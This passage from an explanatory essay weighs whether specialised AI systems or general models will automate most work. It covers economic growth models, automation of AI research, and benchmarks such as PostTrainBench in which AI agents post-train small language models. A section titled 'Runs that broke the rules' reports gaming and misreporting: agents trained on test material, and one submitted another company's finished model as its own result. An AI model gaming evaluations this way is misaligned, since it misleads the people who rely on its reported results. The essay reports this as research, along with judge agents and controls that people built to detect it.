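Suppose four agents each have a three-dimensional task, so the tasks together take up twelve dimensions. With a million examples, the single model's error is about 0.32 and the agents' is 0.04, and the gap widens as the data grows.

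This large advantage comes mostly from the assumptions. Each agent is assigned its part of the problem, while the single model has to learn across all twelve dimensions without using the fact that the data lie in four simpler pieces. If it could discover those pieces, the two exponents would be equal, and the factor *K* would put the agents at a disadvantage. Neural networks tend to find simple patterns, which is a reason to expect that they would discover at least some of this structure.

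The main estimate also assumes that a program sends every task to the right agent and that the tasks have almost nothing in common. Liao and colleagues relax both assumptions. They calculate that errors in assigning tasks limit how many agents are worth having, and that the penalty for compromise shrinks in proportion to the overlap between tasks. If the tasks share 80% of their structure, the penalty falls to a fifth. The overlap in office work is probably large, because judging a claim, reading a contract and answering a customer all use language and common knowledge.

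The two arguments are also in tension. The data argument assumes a model with enough capacity to fit all its training examples. Such a model may have many settings that fit any one task, and some of them may fit every task at once. If so, the model doesn't have to compromise between tasks on those examples. The whole analysis also assumes plentiful data, but work that is hard to automate often has little, and there a general model has the advantage that it can apply what it learned from other work.

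Agent systems may still be a good idea. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that teams of agents often fail, but they blame poorly designed connections between agents, which better engineering might fix. However, the No Free Lunch theorem gives no reason to expect specialists to beat a general model at human work, so the two have to be compared on measured cost and quality.

### Specialists and general models on cost and quality

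Specialisation helps in some fields. Goldfeder and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which made dramatic gains because it was designed and trained for that one task. They expect that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry would do worse than a specialist at each, unless it developed specialised internal parts. Many large models already have such parts and send each input through only some of them. The choice between one system and many is therefore partly a choice between putting specialised parts inside one system and building them as separate systems.

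Training on past claims also helped in the warranty project described earlier, but that project compared the tuned model with an untuned one of similar size. It doesn't show how a much larger general model would have done.

In the 2025 paper *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Peter Belcak and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA made the cost case for small models. An agent makes many calls to a language model, and most are narrow and repetitive, such as picking a tool or filling in a form. A small model is often good enough for these and far cheaper to run. Belcak's team proposes recording an agent's calls to a large model, grouping them into recurring tasks, and training a small model for each group. This partly automates automation, since the large model's work supplies the training data for its replacements.

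This approach also needs a large general model to begin with. The general model does the job first, and narrow models take over whatever proves routine. Unusual cases still go to the general model.

The earlier break-even formula also applies to the choice between a specialist and a general model, with the general model's cost per task replacing the human worker's. Suppose the general model costs 10 cents a task, the specialist costs 1 cent, and building the specialist costs $9,000. The specialist pays off after 100,000 tasks. If automation cuts the building cost to $90, it pays off after 1,000. But if the general model's price falls to 2 cents and building still costs $9,000, the specialist pays off only after 900,000 tasks.

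General models have sometimes outperformed specialised ones. In 2023, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested GPT-4, a general model, against Med-PaLM 2, a Google model tuned for medicine. GPT-4 did better on a standard set of medical question tests, and the researchers had changed only how they prompted it. The prompting took considerable ingenuity, so people were still specialising the system, but through its instructions, which are much cheaper to change than its training.

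A builder of narrow AI therefore competes with the general models it starts from. A specialist can be better than those models when it is finished, but worse than the next general model a few months later. Specialists seem most likely to keep their advantage where a task is common, stable and sensitive to cost, or where it uses data unlike the text and images that general models learn from, but many of the remaining jobs have none of these features.

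### From tools to agents

Even if specialists stay competitive, they may not remain the bounded tools Drexler had in mind. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that competition would lead firms to replace tools with agents. A tool gives an answer and waits for a person to act on it, while an agent takes the action itself. Waiting for people is slow and expensive, so a firm that lets its systems act would tend to outcompete one that doesn't.

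Gwern also thought that agents would become more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations to spend more time on. These choices help it learn, whereas a passive system can use only what people give it.

This argument applies especially to the builder. Getting data, trying designs and deciding what to test next are build steps, and a system that does them well is an agent in Gwern's sense, though the claims program it produces could remain a tool. Gwern's argument therefore makes it unlikely that passive tools alone could automate all work. But an agent need not be general, since a program that trades one kind of bond can be an agent without being able to do anything else. The argument is relevant to AGI only if the builder also has to work in every field.

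Law and liability can hold back the change, as with the insurers that keep a person involved. This is more likely for a decision about a patient than for an experiment on a company's own computers.

### Automating AI research first

In a rival account, AI reaches full automation by first automating AI research. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, describes researchers who hand part of their work to current models. This helps them build better models, which can take on more of the work, until AI does all the research. An older account, from the computer scientist I. J. Good in 1965, starts with a single machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity and then designs better machines. In the blog's version, the process starts earlier, with models that can do only some of the research tasks.

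This route needs far less breadth at the start. A builder of narrow AI for every job has to deal with the work of nurses, lawyers and crop inspectors from early on. An AI researcher needs to be good at programming, mathematics, running experiments and judging results, and much of that work happens on computers with fairly quick feedback. That makes AI research an attractive place to start, though how far companies have automated it is an empirical question.

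According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, a central question for how fast the feedback loop could go is whether doubling the research effort on AI algorithms, with the number of chips unchanged, would at least double the algorithms' quality. If so, each doubling of the AI workforce could be enough to produce the next. If not, the loop could still help without speeding up.

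The weakest step in the argument comes after AI research has been automated. According to the post on Planned Obsolescence, people would probably become obsolete in other work soon afterwards, but the post doesn't explain how that would happen job by job. Better AI researchers could produce a general model that learns new jobs quickly, or a better builder of narrow systems. Either would still need access to the relevant data and workplaces, and the physical jobs would need robots. For example, research could reduce the number of examples an AI needs to learn a nurse's work, but a hospital would still have to give it access to the ward.

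Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that AI research deserves this central place. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a post that criticises their case, summarises them as arguing that AI would matter more to the economy by automating ordinary jobs across it. They note that research and development accounts for only about 20% of US labour productivity growth since 1988. Their argument is about economic growth, so it doesn't show which job machines will master first, but it does give companies a reason to automate ordinary work without waiting for the research loop to finish.

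The two routes could also combine, with AGI coming first and designing the narrow AI that does most of the work. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* describes a hypothetical human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. It would hardly change the economy at first, because almost any worker would be cheaper. But its owners could use it for the most valuable research, or to design cheap narrow systems for common jobs.

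## What economic models say about whether the gains compound

Companies hope that each round of automation will make the next one cheaper, whether they start with ordinary jobs or with AI research. That could fail if the remaining tasks get harder faster than the tools improve, or if a few tasks that still need people hold back everything else.

### Do tools improve faster than tasks get harder?

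Suppose all work comes in ten blocks, each 1.5 times as hard to automate as the one before. These numbers are made up for illustration and don't come from a published model. The first block takes one unit of effort, the second 1.5, the third 2.25 and the tenth about 38. If tools don't improve, all ten blocks take about 113 units, about a third of which goes to the last block.

Now suppose that finishing each block gives the builders better tools, which cut the effort for every later block by 20%. The second block takes 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 units, the third takes 1.44, and the total is about 26. That is much less than without the better tools, but each block still takes more effort than the last. If the tools instead cut effort by 40% per block, the second block takes 0.9 units, the third takes 0.81, and the total is about 6.5.

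Let *d* be the factor by which difficulty grows from one block to the next, and *m* the fraction of the effort that remains after each improvement in tools. Block number *k* then takes (*d* × *m*)^(*k* − 1) units, so effort per block falls only if

*d* × *m* < 1.

When *d* is 1.5, the tools have to cut effort by more than a third per block. Small differences around this threshold become large over a long series. If *d* × *m* is 0.9, an endless series of blocks would take ten units in total. If it is 1.2, the twentieth block alone would take about 32 units.

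The result changes a good deal if one build step must stay human. Suppose a tenth of the effort on the first block goes into a step the tools can't help with, such as agreeing on what counts as a good result, and that this step gets harder at the same rate as everything else, while the tools cut the rest by 40% per block. Total effort is then about 17 units instead of 6.5. Effort per block falls slightly until the third block and then climbs, and by the tenth block the human step takes 92% of it.

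If the human step stays the same size for every block, the total is just under seven units, so the step hardly matters. It could matter more if it grows with the difficulty of the job. Agreeing on what makes a good head teacher is a much bigger decision than choosing a severity threshold for car claims, which suggests that the human step does grow for at least some jobs.

Nobody knows *d* or *m* for work in general. Tests of how fast AI is getting better at building AI provide evidence about *m*, and studies of what it costs to automate particular jobs do so for *d*.

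### Why the last few per cent matter

If the machines do a share *s* of all tasks for free, the rise in total output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one task's output can replace another's. If σ is 0, the economy needs every task in fixed proportions, as a car needs one engine and four wheels. At higher values, more of one task's output can partly make up for a shortage of another's. Economists who study automation usually assume that σ is below 1, so no amount of one task's output can fully replace another's.

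They often write total output *Y* as a kind of average over the outputs *y* of all the tasks:

*Y* = (average of *y*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative. At the start, workers are spread evenly and every task's output is 1, so *Y* is 1. Then machines make the output of a share *s* of the tasks practically unlimited. A huge number raised to a negative power is close to zero, so these tasks drop out of the sum. The workers who used to do them move to the remaining tasks, each of which now has 1/(1 − *s*) times as many people. Total output becomes

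*Y* = [(1 − *s*) × (1/(1 − *s*))^ρ]^(1/ρ) = (1 − *s*)^(−1/(1 − σ)).

The table gives the multiple by which output rises.

| Share of tasks that become free | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 |
| 95% | 20 | 72 | 400 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 |

Each halving of the human share multiplies output by the same amount. Going from 98% to 99% automation therefore has the same proportional effect as going from 0% to 50%. At 100% the formula gives infinite output, which in practice means that something other than labour, such as energy or the supply of machines, limits production.

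These gains depend heavily on workers moving to the remaining tasks. If everyone whose task disappears stays idle, the exponent shrinks to −σ/(1 − σ). With 90% of tasks free, output then rises tenfold if σ is 0.5 but doesn't change if σ is 0.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply this second formula to two examples in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* The first is software, which makes up about 2% of the US economy. If machines took over all of this work and did it with infinite productivity, and nothing else changed, total output would rise by only about 2% when σ is 0.5. In the second example, machines do half of all paid labour, roughly the part that someone could do remotely on a computer. That work accounts for a third of the economy, and infinite productivity at it would raise output by less than a fifth when σ is 0.3. In the simple economy above, where workers move to the remaining tasks,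 infinite productivity at a third of all tasks raises output by 78%. The figure for a real economy would depend on how quickly workers can change occupations, for example from accountant to electrician.

### Karnofsky's 99% objection

Holden Karnofsky has argued in a series of essays that AI could make this the most important century in history by automating science and technology. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he says the weakest part of that case is the possibility that AI automates only 99% of what scientific progress needs. For example, AI might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or run them but be unable to get regulatory clearance. The remaining 1% could slow everything down. He adds that people who forecast full automation in surveys may be picturing slightly less than that, with much smaller effects.

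According to the table, free machine work on 99% of tasks would still raise output at least a hundredfold. But this jump would happen only once, and growth would then depend again on how fast people improve at the last 1%. The hundredfold figure also assumes that more people can speed up whatever remains, which they can't do if the remaining step is waiting for an experiment to finish.

Karnofsky accepts most of the objection but replies that only a small set of activities would need extreme automation. If AI could develop ever more efficient computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes, these could reinforce one another and produce explosive growth in energy, materials and computing power, even if people still ran every kindergarten. He acknowledges that he has not shown how each activity in the loop could run without people.

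A result that Trammell and Korinek review supports the logic of this reply. If machines can replace people in making machines, the stock of machines can grow quickly on its own, even while consumer goods and services still need labour. But if those goods and services need people and machines in combination, with σ below 1, consumption remains limited by how productive people are. Karnofsky's loop could therefore make some parts of the economy, such as heavy industry, enormous while doing little to lower the price of childcare, and it would not by itself automate all work.

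### Automating production and automating research

Trammell and Korinek compare machines that do ordinary production with machines that do research. When machines do ordinary production, the supply of workers no longer limits output. Growth then depends on how many new machines each machine can build in a year. If that number stays constant, output grows exponentially even without new inventions. If it rises, growth speeds up. For example, the number of machines might double in the first year and triple in the second.

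They also show that full automation doesn't require machines to get cheaper. Wages usually rise in a growing economy, so even an expensive machine eventually costs less than a worker. This applies only if someone can build a machine for the job at some finite cost.

Natural resources could limit this growth, and economists get very different results depending on their other assumptions. In Trammell and Korinek's model, land and other resources receive 5% of income and technology keeps improving. Full automation then raises the long-run growth rate more than tenfold. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, give minerals 10% of income and leave out other technological progress. Growth eventually stops because each extra machine has fewer minerals to work with and adds less output than the one before.

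Automating research alone has less certain effects. In the model that Trammell and Korinek use, the growth rate of technology depends on the current level of technology, *A*, and on the amount of research:

growth of *A* is proportional to *A*^(−β) × research^λ.

The number β measures how much harder new ideas become as technology advances, and λ measures how much extra research helps. When machines do the research, better technology raises output, which pays for more machines, which do more research. Growth explodes if λ is greater than β. This condition is closely related to the one on the ten blocks, because both depend on whether the help from past progress outweighs the growing difficulty.

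The ratio λ/β has to exceed 1 for an explosion, and published estimates vary widely. For the whole economy, Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about 1/3. Another is about 3/5, after allowing for the fall in researchers' average ability as the profession expanded. (AI developers could avoid that problem by copying their best model.) The estimate for computer chips is about 5, assuming the industry gained nothing from progress elsewhere, and the estimate for the efficiency of AI software is above 1. On these numbers, automating all research but no production would not sustain exponential growth with a constant population, but growth in a narrower loop in chips or software might explode.

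Even an unsustainable burst of research could be large. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about ten million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That computing capacity has been doubling about every ten months. The burst could also hasten the development of machines that do everything else. However, Trammell and Korinek warn that researchers may need information that only real economic activity produces. In that case, the rest of the economy would limit the pace of research, no matter how many brilliant virtual researchers there were.

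Aghion, Jones and Jones had already reached similar conclusions in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In their model, if machines did all the work of producing ideas, and past ideas made new ones easier to find, incomes would become infinite in finite time. If people still had to do some of the research, and σ was below 1, a single round of automation would raise the level of technology without permanently raising its growth rate. Repeated rounds could keep growth going, because the same number of scientists would concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

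Aghion and colleagues also describe limits that would remain after full automation. If good ideas are running out, AI is like a better fisherman, and "it would not change what is in the pond." Physical laws are another limit. Computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, but power plants have improved only modestly because thermodynamics caps their efficiency. Economic growth did not accelerate over that period. In their account, growth ultimately depends on the essential things that are hardest to improve.

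### Does the supply of hard tasks run out?

An economy can come very close to full automation and still grow at an ordinary rate. Aghion and colleagues simulate one in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, so people's share of the work shrinks toward zero. Growth settles at about 2% a year, with about a third of all income going to the owners of machines and the rest to workers. The automated goods become so cheap that people spend little on them, while the few remaining human tasks become expensive. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it is one reason farming is now such a small share of rich economies.

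Whether an economy stays in this state depends on whether the hard tasks ever run out. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computation a machine would need to do them, and assume that machines become able to do steadily harder ones. Their tasks are much smaller than the ones in job descriptions. For example, they break teaching economics down into tasks such as recalling a theory, reading students' faces and grading problem sets.

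In Korinek and Suh's model, some tasks always remain for people if there is no upper limit on how difficult tasks can be. In their business-as-usual simulation, machines take over about 1% of the remaining tasks a year, and output and wages both grow at roughly the pace of the past century. If difficulty has a limit, machines eventually reach it and can do every task. They simulate full automation after 20 years and after five, and in both cases growth rises to about 18% a year.

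Wages rise at first, then collapse some time before machines take over the last task. Displaced workers crowd into the shrinking set of human tasks until labour there is no longer scarce. After that, a worker earns only what an equivalent machine would. In a fourth simulation, machines take over many tasks quickly but leave a long tail of hard ones. Wages collapse, but they begin to recover around year nine, once there are enough machines to make labour scarce again.

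The main argument for a limit is that human brains can do only a finite amount of computing. New jobs might not change this, because they recombine old abilities. Korinek and Suh point out that writing prompts for an AI involves defining a goal, reading the output and deciding whether to try again, all of which people did long before. This is a good argument that a machine could in principle do any job, but it is a much weaker guide to timing, because having enough computing power doesn't guarantee that anybody knows how to use it for the task. The 5- and 20-year timelines in the simulations come from a 2023 guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, so the simulations can't be evidence for either one.

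Korinek and Suh also allow for jobs that people choose to reserve for humans, such as judge or priest. If there are enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even after machines can do everything.

### How quickly would the weak links disappear?

Jones and Tonetti try to answer this from history. They call the tasks that hold back output weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. In a separate paper, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones uses research as an example. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

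For each of several US industries, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list essential tasks and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in different years. They combined the answers with official data on output, capital and labour. Machines improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Automation helped mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. If businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, but existing machines had kept improving, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

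Their forward-looking model includes a loop in which automation raises output, output pays for research, and research leads to more automation. If machines improve as fast as they have across private business, growth rises slowly, reaching only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

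A permanent exception eventually makes an enormous difference. If machines become infinitely good at 95% of tasks but can never do the other 5%, then with σ at 0.3 and workers staying on their current tasks, output rises about 3.6-fold. Growth then slows to the rate at which people improve at the last 5%. But under the private-business assumptions, the paths with and without such an exception are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, much like the early rounds of the earlier example in which coverage levels off.

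The history behind these projections is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate how fast automation happened, which they call a "heroic measurement." When they assume it happened half as fast as estimated, the minimum gap between machine and human improvement in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They describe all their figures as preliminary.

Critics object more to using the past as a guide. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to a talk by Jones, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, against 13% in the fastest scenario it attributes to him. The disagreement is mainly about how early automation will happen and how much the weak links will limit growth. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) likewise attributes the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI company leaders largely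 to weak links. Even the fast scenario is based on the record of one industry's hardware, so it would not capture a machine that could learn most office jobs within a few years of each other. But the critics' argument does not show that the hardest tasks will become easier to automate.

### Data as a by-product of work

Most of these models treat automation as a result of better ideas or more computing power. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, focus on data. In their model, doing a task produces data about it, and the data makes machines better at that task. A machine's productivity at a task is proportional to

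data^η, where η is between 0 and 1.

If η is 0.5, for example, a machine needs four times the data to become twice as productive.

When tasks can't easily replace one another, the economy approaches full automation. Such tasks cause bottlenecks, but the economy has to keep doing them, so it keeps producing data about them, and machines eventually learn them. If tasks can replace one another very easily (if σ is greater than 1/η), companies can concentrate on what machines already do well. The other tasks then produce too little data for machines to catch up, and automation can stop partway.

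Data about one task can also help with another. Farboodi and colleagues expect a model trained to write emails to be good at advertising copy too, but not at driving a car. They show that if data from any task can reach every other task, even indirectly through a chain of related ones, full automation follows in the long run, however easily tasks can replace one another. This may take a long time, though. If a core of closely related industries shares data freely but little reaches the rest of the economy, machines may take over the core quickly while people still do most other work.

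With a fixed stock of machines, the last tasks take a very long time to automate, because the share of work left to people shrinks as a power law, which is much slower in the long run than exponential decline. For example, if the human share were 10% after ten years and fell in inverse proportion to time, it would reach 1% only after a hundred years. If the economy can keep adding machines, the result reverses, and growth explodes in finite time while wages stagnate.

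This model suits self-driving cars, which record data as they work, but it is too optimistic about jobs that nobody records. In the model, every hour of work by a person or a machine produces usable data, but a nurse's shift produces none unless the hospital records what happened. Farboodi and colleagues acknowledge that companies now pay doctors, lawyers and bankers to create training data for tasks that AI can't yet do. They think the lack of data may be a temporary problem that paid experts and workplace recording will solve. That seems plausible for office work on a computer but less so for private work, such as therapy or a delicate negotiation.

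### Computing power as the limit

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that AI can do every kind of work with some finite amount of computing, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. He divides work into bottleneck tasks, which the economy needs to keep growing, and supplementary tasks, which it can grow without. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while live performance and hospitality may be supplementary.

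Machines eventually take over all the bottleneck tasks, though people may still do some of that work alongside them. People may also keep some supplementary work that machines could do, because the computing power is worth more elsewhere. Output then grows at the same rate as computing power, and labour's share of income falls toward zero. Workers still earn something, but never more than the cost of the computing needed to do the same work. If AI also does science, output grows faster than computing power, but growth doesn't explode.

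The last result depends on Restrepo's assumption that computing power grows at a fixed exponential rate. If a richer economy spent part of its extra output on chips, computing power would grow faster as technology improved, and economic growth could keep accelerating. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation that anyone can run with their own assumptions, includes this feedback. In the model, investment in chips and research increases the computing power available for training and running AI. AI can then do a larger share of tasks, which raises output, and part of that output is reinvested in AI.

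GATE also lets users choose whether displaced workers move to the remaining tasks or leave the workforce for good, the two cases in the bottleneck formula. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model uses a simple rule for which tasks AI takes over, and that it leaves out the appearance of new tasks and the availability of data. Users therefore can't directly test what would happen if some jobs produced no useful data.

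### What the models take for granted

Economists disagree more about the assumptions of these models than about the mathematics. Nearly all of the models produce very fast growth if machines can do every task and the economy can reinvest the proceeds in more machines. They produce slow growth, at least eventually, if some essential tasks must stay human and people improve at them slowly. Most of the models simply assume that such tasks do or don't exist. Restrepo's, for example, assumes there are none.

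The value of σ matters almost as much. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, and Korinek and Suh use 0.5. In the table above, automating 99% of tasks produces a 720-fold gain at 0.3 and a 10,000-fold gain at 0.5. A single number may also poorly describe how businesses respond to a bottleneck, because they can sometimes redesign the work to avoid it. For example, email removed the need to sort and deliver most office letters, so those tasks didn't have to be automated.

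The models also don't show whether narrow AI could automate everything before AGI exists, because their equations track only whether a machine does a task, not whether that machine is one general model or one of a thousand specialised programs. Korinek and Suh, like Restrepo, define AGI by the tasks that AI can do, so their results about growth and wages would apply to full automation by either route.

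These models also mostly leave out the work of building each automation. In Korinek and Suh's model, machines can do a task as soon as the general level of technology is high enough, and in GATE, as soon as there is enough computing power. Farboodi and colleagues' model also accounts for data. No one in these models has to define a good result, test the new system, or notice when it stops working.

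## Controlled tests of AI that builds AI

Experiments can measure some of the AI-building work that economists' models leave out. Researchers give a program a task and a way of scoring the result, then see what it builds.

Early programs of this kind searched a narrow range of options. In 2017, Google researchers Barret Zoph and Quoc Le presented a method in which one neural network proposed designs for another. Their software trained each design on a standard data set, measured its accuracy, and used the result to improve the next proposals. Other automated machine learning software transformed the columns of a data table, chose among types of model, and tuned the training settings.

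People had to set up nearly everything else in advance. They picked the task, collected the data, chose the score, and listed the components the software could combine. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper on automated training, notes that even language-model agents for this kind of engineering have mostly worked with fixed data. An insurer with a tidy table of past claims, each marked severe or minor, could get a good program for sorting new ones this way. The warranty team described earlier started with two million hurried notes and no scale for judging answers, so it would still have had most of its work to do.

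### How PostTrainBench works

Agents built on language models can attempt more of the job because they can write programs, search the web and respond to error messages. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested them on post-training, the further training that makes a raw language model good at following instructions or at a particular task. A raw model has learned to continue text, and it often fails to answer a question in a usable form.

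An agent receives one of four small raw models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and must train it to score well on one of seven tests. The tests cover contest mathematics, school arithmetic, graduate-level science, coding, creative writing, health advice, and function calling, which means issuing a correctly formed command to other software. The agent has ten hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, with internet access and a script that scores the model on the test. It gets no starter code, training data or recommended settings, and nobody answers its questions. It may use any data except the test's own material, and it may not submit a finished model from elsewhere.

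Four models and seven tests make 28 combinations. To get one overall figure, Rank and colleagues average each test's score across the four models and then weight the tests. The weight of a test is proportional to

1 / (score of the makers' own versions − score of the untouched models).

The makers' post-training raised the function-calling score by 83.5 points and the science score by 27.7, so a point on the science test counts three times as much as one on the function-calling test.

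In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. The untouched models averaged 7.5%, and the versions their makers had post-trained and released averaged 51.1%. By this measure the agent closed a little over a third of the gap between the two.

Part of that gain was easy to get. When the researchers showed the raw models a few worked examples before each question, the average rose to 18.1% without any training. Raw models often score below their ability because they answer in the wrong format. The smallest one got 8.5% on four-choice science questions, where guessing would get 25%. Rank and colleagues expected that agents could reach the 30% range fairly easily by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers, and that getting near 50% would take more advanced methods.

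### A run that cost $4.62 in fees

In one published run, Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours to improve Google's Gemma-3-4B at HumanEval, a test in which a model completes short Python functions.

The agent listed seven tasks, checked the time and the chip, and tested the raw model on 20 problems, of which the model got none right. The agent then searched the web for a public collection of coding exercises and wrote a training program. The program filtered out any exercise containing one of more than 70 function names from the test, so that the model would not train on the answers.

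The agent first planned to train on about 203,000 examples twice, but the training hit a time limit after nearly six hours, when it was only 38% complete. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and went through them once. That training finished, but the scoring script failed because the new model lacked a configuration file, which the agent identified and downloaded. The model now solved 28.7% of 150 problems. A last round of training on 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3%.

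With worked examples alone, this model had scored 0.5% on the same test, so the improvement was not just a matter of format. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in API fees for using Claude. Renting the chip would add $23 to $28 at the prices Rank and colleagues give. The total of around $30 is very little for a custom-trained model, but it excludes the cost of creating the test, which OpenAI researchers had already published in 2021.

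People make the same mistake in their own projects, and the agent's recovery is probably more informative than its final score. Older automated machine learning systems could try another setting when a run went badly. This agent changed its plan after a timeout and fixed an unrelated software fault, which an engineer would previously have had to do.

### Beating the makers on one test

On a few narrow targets, agents did better than the companies that made the models. One agent trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Another trained SmolLM3-3B to score 91%, compared with 84% for the official release, even though the AI company Hugging Face had trained that release to use tools. On the science test, an agent scored 33%, compared with Google's 31%.

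The makers had expert teams and, typically, thousands of hours of chip time, but they had to produce a model that could chat, reason, write code and behave safely, while each agent worked toward a single score. The comparison is unfair to the makers as a contest between engineers, but it is useful for studying the automation of ordinary work, because an insurer that wants a claims sorter only needs it to sort claims.

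But function calling suits an agent unusually well, because each question has an exact answer that a program can check instantly, and the internet has plenty of similar examples. The systems Claude Opus 4.6 built averaged 75.9% on function calling, but 5.0% on contest mathematics and 7.8% on creative writing, where the makers' versions averaged 29.2% and 70.2%. An agent that can build one kind of narrow system may therefore be poor at building another.

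### Runs that broke the rules

Some agents trained on material from the test, and one submitted the maker's finished model after its own training had failed. An AI judge reads the code from each run, and if it finds a violation, the run gets the untouched model's score. Claude Opus 4.6, the most successful agent in March, was also flagged most often, 12 times in 84 runs.

The overall figure therefore mixes an agent's skill at training with how often the judge catches it cheating. A skilled agent that breaks the rules can rank below a weaker one that follows them, and any violation the judge misses makes an agent look better than it is. Whether a violation was deliberate is also hard to establish. One section of the public function-calling data is labelled as training data but contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the OpenAI model behind the 89% result, often failed to detect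 this in other runs.

Tighter controls may help. In *RSI-Master*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets agents handle data, training and evaluation only through a fixed set of commands. The agents that do the training see their overall scores but not the test questions or answers, and separate reviewing agents check where each result came from. Du and colleagues recorded no rule-breaking. However, people had to design those controls, and an insurer would need similar controls before it could trust an agent's report that a new claims program works.

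### Progress since March 2026

Scores on the original seven tests have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, averaged 9.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, averaged 17.1%. The version of *PostTrainBench* at the ICML machine learning conference gives 27.9% for the best agent. In November 2026, *TrainExplorer* listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 36.2% and reported 39.0% for its own system. The makers' versions were still at 51.1%.

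Better software around the models accounts for some of this. TrainExplorer runs on GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model that averaged 31.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's general software for coding agents. Its designers noticed that agents tend to settle on a training method early and then spend their time on small adjustments. So they gave a planning agent a library of more than 300 research papers, which it uses to suggest a range of methods to try. Other agents propose one change at a time, make it, and compare the result with the previous version, because an agent that changes the data and the training settings together can't tell which change helped.

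TrainExplorer switched methods in 37.5% of cases, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. Removing the planning stage lowered its average on the smallest model from 37.8% to 32.5%, and removing the rule about single changes lowered it to 34.2%. Both parts seem to matter, but they are pieces of scientific method that people had to build in.

*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) draws even more openly on human know-how. It gives the agent tools based on the habits of experienced engineers: inspect the data in its final format, do a small trial before a long run, evaluate every model the same way, and write down what happened. With these tools, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 23.2% to 26.9%. When an agent improves because people have told it how to work, its score overstates how much of the job it has taken over, though people need to write such tools only once.

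In *RSI-Prime*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) let an AI learn the habits from experience. They collected 350 complete records of agents training models and kept only runs in which the new model had closed more than half the gap between the raw model and the maker's version. Because a successful run can still contain bad choices, they had the open model GLM-5.3 judge each decision. They then trained the same model on the good decisions, leaving the bad ones visible as context. Its score at building models rose from 36.6 to 48.2. Some of the training material overlapped with the coding test, but that test accounts for only about half a point of the gain.

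This is good evidence that a record of building AI can produce a better builder. The economic argument in the previous section depends on evidence like this, because effort per task falls only if tools improve faster than tasks get harder. But the experiment covers only one round of improvement on one raw model, so it can't establish a lasting rate of improvement.

### Why the newer scores are hard to compare

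Zheng and colleagues' scores come from version 1.2 of PostTrainBench, which drops the function-calling test and changes how the tests are weighted. The scores also cover only one raw model, Qwen3-4B from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba's own version of that model scores 61.2 under these rules. Yu and colleagues put it at 63.8 under the older seven-test formula. Du and colleagues ran their own evaluation, took a plain average of seven tests, and put it at 66.5. The model is the same, so the differences come from the scoring. The 39.0 for TrainExplorer and the 48.2 for GLM-5.3 therefore aren't directly comparable.

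Zheng and colleagues retrieved the official version 1.2 results for Qwen3-4B in early November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first at 53.7, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed at 50.8, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 47.8. The order could differ for other raw models.

Fable 5.1 beat Alibaba's version on writing, health advice and coding, and came close on school arithmetic. Most of the remaining gap was in contest mathematics, where it scored 25.3% against Alibaba's 53.3%. This is a big change from March, when agents' wins were mostly on function calling. However, each of Fable 5.1's results still comes from a separate model trained for a single test, while Alibaba uses one model for all of them.

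### Building a broad model

In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to produce one model that did well on every ability tested. They gave four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 eight GPUs each and 104 hours to improve the raw Qwen3-4B at mathematics, logic, code, general knowledge, following instructions, and multi-step household tasks in a simulated home. The agents could see their scores on one set of tests. A second set, which covered the same abilities with different questions, was hidden from them.

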